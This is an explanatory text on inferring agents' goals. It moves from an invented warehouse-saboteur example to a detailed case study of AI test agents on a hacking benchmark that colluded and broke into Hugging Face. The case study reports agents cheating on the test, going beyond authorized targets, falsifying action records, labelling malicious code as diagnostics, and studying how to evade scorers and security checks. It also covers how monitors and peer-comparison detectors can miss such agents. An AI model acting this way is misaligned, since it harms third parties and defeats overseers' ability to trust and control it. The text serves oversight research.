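RESC, an early plan recognizer for simulated air combat, used a similar rule. If an opponent's turn could mean either that it was fleeing or firing a missile, RESC assumed it was firing. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka report that this caused problems because RESC didn't account for how likely a missile was, and its designers had to add further rules to restrain it.

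The table shows the same problem in the warehouse, using invented figures. The team loses 40 loads to sabotage if nobody prevents it. Stopping a robot loses the team five loads, plus another three if the robot was fetching batteries, since that would have saved three loads. A second robot that checks the suspect's work prevents half of the damage on average.

| Response to a warning | Robot has a listed goal | Robot is fetching batteries | Saboteur wants the fuse box | Saboteur wants something else |
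|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lock the fuse box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Have another robot check its work | 2 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Stop it until a person has investigated | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-case losses are 40, 41, 22 and 8 loads, and maximin stops the robot after every warning because stopping has the smallest. Most warnings, however, are not about saboteurs. Per 1,000 episodes, the detector from the earlier example gives an average of 0.9 warnings about saboteurs, 18 about helpful robots with unlisted goals and 9.8 about robots with listed goals. Stopping all these robots loses about 197 loads, while ignoring the warnings loses 36. Stopping every flagged robot would be worthwhile only if each act of sabotage caused a loss of more than about 219 loads.

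If the fuse box is the only vulnerable place, an observer that locks it after every warning loses about 29 loads, slightly fewer than if it did nothing. If the saboteur wants something else, the observer loses about 65 loads with the same response. Knowing what a robot could damage therefore helps the observer a lot, even if the observer can't name the goal.

Maximin also needs a limit on what counts as possible, because an observer that considers every imaginable goal can always think of something worse. The observer should consider only what the robot could do with its tools and access. Maximin is more defensible when the harm would be irreversible and stopping the robot has little downside.

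### Trusting the robot less

The observer can also respond by changing how much it relies on its own conclusions. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm learned less from a push that it couldn't explain. A goal recognizer can do something similar by raising each likelihood to a power w between zero and one:

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G)^w P(G)

With w at 0.2, the observer assigns A a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.9999 after the saboteur's ten moves, so it is less likely to make plans that depend on the robot arriving at A.

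A false warning delays recognition of the robot's goal. An honest robot heading for A normally needs about five moves to make the observer 99 percent sure of its goal. With w at 0.2, it needs about 23. If A is ten squares away, the robot arrives after about 17 moves, so a gate that opens only at 99 percent would still be closed. Smaller updates also do not protect the fuse box, because they change only what the observer believes.

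Relying less on the robot can limit damage that the observer cannot predict. The team could have another robot take over the flagged robot's urgent loads or check its reports of leaking batteries. This helps even against a saboteur that does harm by omission. But in the table, the team loses about 75 loads per 1,000 episodes if it checks a robot's work after every warning, because it also loses loads by checking honest robots. Checking makes more sense for a few critical jobs than for everything a flagged robot does.

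A person can often find out things that the robot's movements don't reveal, such as whether a supervisor authorized the trip. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the 28.7 warnings takes almost five hours, and an average of 0.9 of them involve saboteurs. The robot may also reach the fuse box before the review ends. If it is ten moves away and takes five seconds per move, it will arrive in less than a minute, so the observer may have to lock the box while waiting for an answer.

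The observer can reduce these losses by reserving the most disruptive response for the most serious warnings. After each warning, it could run the harm assessment from the earlier example, which flags 80 percent of saboteurs and 5 percent of harmless robots, and stop only the robots that the assessment also flags. The total loss, including sabotage by the robots it lets go, would then fall to about 20 loads per 1,000 episodes. This is less than the loss from ignoring every warning or from locking the fuse box each time, provided that the assessment requires few resources and finishes before the robot arrives.

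## What do cases and experiments with AI agents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. Investigators had far more evidence about these agents than the warehouse observer has about its robot, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, but the published accounts still differ about what the agents were trying to get.

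### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attempt succeeded. The instructions ruled out every other way of getting the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, though they did not intend this.

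Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

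According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Ethical concerns rarely stopped the agents from attacking Hugging Face, but when one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which actually alerted one.

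### Two accounts of the objective

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the objective was to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Fortune (2026) reported the same motive eight days later. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August technical report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

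Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand ExploitGym's scorer, the program that determines whether an agent has passed. Their strongest evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, within hours of setting up the message board. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, the agents believed that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in a forbidden way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked, so that they could fool it.

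OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Breaking into another company was an enormous detour by comparison. An observer that knew how the scorer worked and applied Ramírez and Geffner's cost formula would therefore wrongly infer that passing the test was an unlikely goal. The detour makes sense only given the agents' false belief, but classical recognition usually assumes that the actor and the observer share the same domain model.

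The two proposed objectives also predict much the same behavior during the attack. An agent looking for solutions and one looking for information about the scorer would both search for credentials, download private datasets and read records of earlier runs. If an observer's list contained only "steal the solutions", that goal would still fit most of what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents' earlier behavior distinguishes the two better. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most activity on the message board was about ways to replace the target programs, falsify records or tamper with the scoring. An agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to keep working on these projects after getting it.

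Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test by cheating, but the difference between them matters for predicting what such agents will do next. An agent that wants a solution should stop when it has one, and a defender can concentrate on guarding the solutions. An agent that wants to understand the scorer may keep going after it has a solution, and may also target evaluation software, logs and records of past tests.

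### How investigators inferred the motive

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they used analysis programs running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. To study motives, they had a program label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The program could give an agent several labels.

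| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels total 367, an average of 3.7 reasons per agent. At least 86 agents had both of the two most common reasons. When the program assigned each agent one main reason, it was the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent.

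An agent's interest in the scorer is weak evidence of its main motive. Only three agents were not labeled as having this interest, so at least 27 of the roughly 30 that mainly wanted solutions or records had the label. Even if every agent that mainly wanted to understand the scorer also had it, the label would multiply the odds of that motive by only about 1.1.

The 60 percent figure therefore depends on which of several reasons the program labeled as most important. If 15 of those 60 agents belonged in the other group, the two motives would be tied at 45 each. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also found the two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

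The agents' objectives also varied. One of the attack's main coordinators hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its own task. Another influential agent hoped that Hugging Face's network would lead to the machines running the target programs. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something useful to share. A statement about what "the agents" wanted therefore summarizes about 700 actors, whereas most goal recognizers assume one actor with one goal.

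### Stated reasoning as evidence

The agents' written reasoning is their own account of why they made each move, which classical recognizers don't have. How far an observer can trust that account depends on who the agent expects to read it.

In this case, the agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, so the situation was close to keyhole recognition. OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. A saboteur that knew about the monitoring could write down a harmless reason for everything it did, so models' reasoning may become less informative than it was in July.

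At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified actions. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. Because these agents had been working on ways to falsify the record of what they did, it is hard to justify treating that record as firmer evidence than what they said, as people often do with actions and statements.

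The programs that read the transcripts also made mistakes. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. A search for falsified actions missed at least one known case. One classifier found that at least 20 percent of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent.

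Some of the errors may have favored the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues asked for a second review, another program suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers noticed no outright lies in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have detected them.

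Missing data is a smaller concern. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later provided a much fuller set. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in that set. Because some transcripts had gaps, the researchers estimate that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

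The agents' actions, messages and reasoning together give strong evidence that they knowingly attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They were probably mainly after the scorer, since that explains why they continued once they had the flags. The split between 60 and 30 percent is only a rough estimate.

### Testing an inferred objective

An experiment could provide better evidence than more reading. If OpenAI told some agents that the scorer checks only the flag, agents that wanted to get past the imagined check should submit the flag and stop, while agents with some other objective should carry on. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

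In a related experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model had the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. The behavior therefore depends heavily on the setting, but this result doesn't show which objective the agents had in July.

OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found one in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. In a training run that contributed to the main model, the agent tried to probe infrastructure outside the task more often over time. These records help explain how the model could have learned to cheat, but they don't favor either account of the attack, because a model that has learned to take shortcuts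 might steal a solution or try to fool a scorer.

Nobody can look up the right answer in the Hugging Face case. In an audit exercise, by contrast, designers give a model an objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and *AuditBench* (2026) is part of later work on automated audits. Since the designers know the answer, they can count false findings as well as successes. They can also compare investigators who only observe the model's behavior with others who examine its training data or its internals, the numerical states it computes as it works. Success with training data would be weaker evidence that an observer could identify an agent's objective from its behavior alone.

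A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises during a task. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody trained the agents to study ExploitGym's scorer. That aim came from impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about the scoring and messages from other agents. Auditors who examined the model beforehand, without those conditions, might have found it willing to cheat but would have had little reason to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

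### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's monitoring had already picked up unusual behavior several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security monitor flagged network scanning, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board |
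| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making some fixes |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A monitor flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began to contain them |

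Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitor raised an alert about unexplained behavior without having to identify the agents' goal. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

One possible reason is that a listed goal explained part of the alert. An agent taking a hacking test can be expected to scan a network, so tracing the activity to ExploitGym may have made it seem normal. But the test did not explain why agents meant to work separately were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of incident detection and response did not see the significance of this communication at the time.

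The sequence looks clearer in hindsight than it could have in June. A list of alerts that preceded an attack doesn't show how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Similarly, OpenAI found that an automated reviewer from its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested, but those runs came from the incident, so the result doesn't measure how often the reviewer would flag honest agents.

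Tracking only the total number of incidents could also have misled an observer. In one of the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI could have used the difficulty of the tasks to decide which agents to watch. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. An observer could watch agents more closely when they had spent a long time on a task that no model had solved, without guessing what they would try next.

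### When most of the group joins in

A team can also look for agents that behave differently from the rest. Researchers have tested several detectors for groups of language-model agents, including *BlindGuard* (2025), on attacks absent from training. These tests address unlisted goals, but the Hugging Face case poses a problem for any detector that treats the majority's behavior as normal.

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were active on the message board around the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 percent of them joined the attack. A detector that flagged unusual members of this group would have flagged the 53 or fewer that didn't join. Elsewhere in the transcripts, one agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it, so it would have been an outlier too.

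Comparing agents with one another would have worked better earlier, while the attackers were still a minority. When the agents first confirmed that they could read files from a Hugging Face server, only about 20 percent of those on the board were taking part in the attack. That share passed 90 percent later the same day.

The choice of comparison group also matters. The 700 attackers' behavior was normal on the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the attackers made up 3.5 percent of it. To see that their behavior was rare, an observer would have had to compare them with agents that had never found the board.

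Learning normal behavior in advance avoids this problem only if the examples don't contain the behavior the detector is meant to catch. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, so a detector trained on records from June could have learned that such messages were normal.

Agents that run on the same model also don't judge independently. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade many others. Asking a second copy to check the first may add less protection than an independent check would. Some agents treated the message board as an authority and reported problems there instead of to a human.

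In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how the detector works and changes its behavior to avoid detection. The Hugging Face agents often wrote about avoiding automated security checks but seldom about avoiding humans, and they spent days studying a scorer they only imagined. Agents like these might study a detector just as persistently if they knew about it. A high detection rate on a fixed set of attacks absent from the detector's training data would not show how well it handles adaptive attacks.

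### When the actions are text

In the warehouse, the observer knows which move was made. The Hugging Face agents' actions were mostly commands, code and messages, which an observer has to interpret before using them as evidence about a goal, and this adds another source of error. Wijk and colleagues combined attempts to falsify records and attempts to trick the scorer into one category because their classifier could not reliably separate them.

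An agent's description of its action can also be false, as when the agent labeled its malicious change as diagnostics. A recognizer that relied on the label would have counted the change as evidence of an honest purpose. To avoid this mistake, it would have had to examine the code or what the code did when it ran.

There was no complete domain model either, because the agents kept inventing new ways of working together, including personal mailboxes, vetoes and signatures that proved who had written a message. A planner can't calculate the lowest-cost route to a goal without a list of the available actions, so cost formulas can't be applied directly. Language models can instead propose goals and judge how well each one explains the text, but then errors in the language model's judgment replace errors in the domain model.

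Text does have a large advantage over physical movement, because an agent's messages may state its purpose outright. The warehouse robot's westward moves can't reveal whether it wants batteries or the fuse box. Similarly, the agents' downloads on the Hugging Face servers could hardly have shown, by themselves, whether the agents were interested in the scorer or in solutions. Investigators could begin to tell because the agents had spent three days discussing the scorer with one another.
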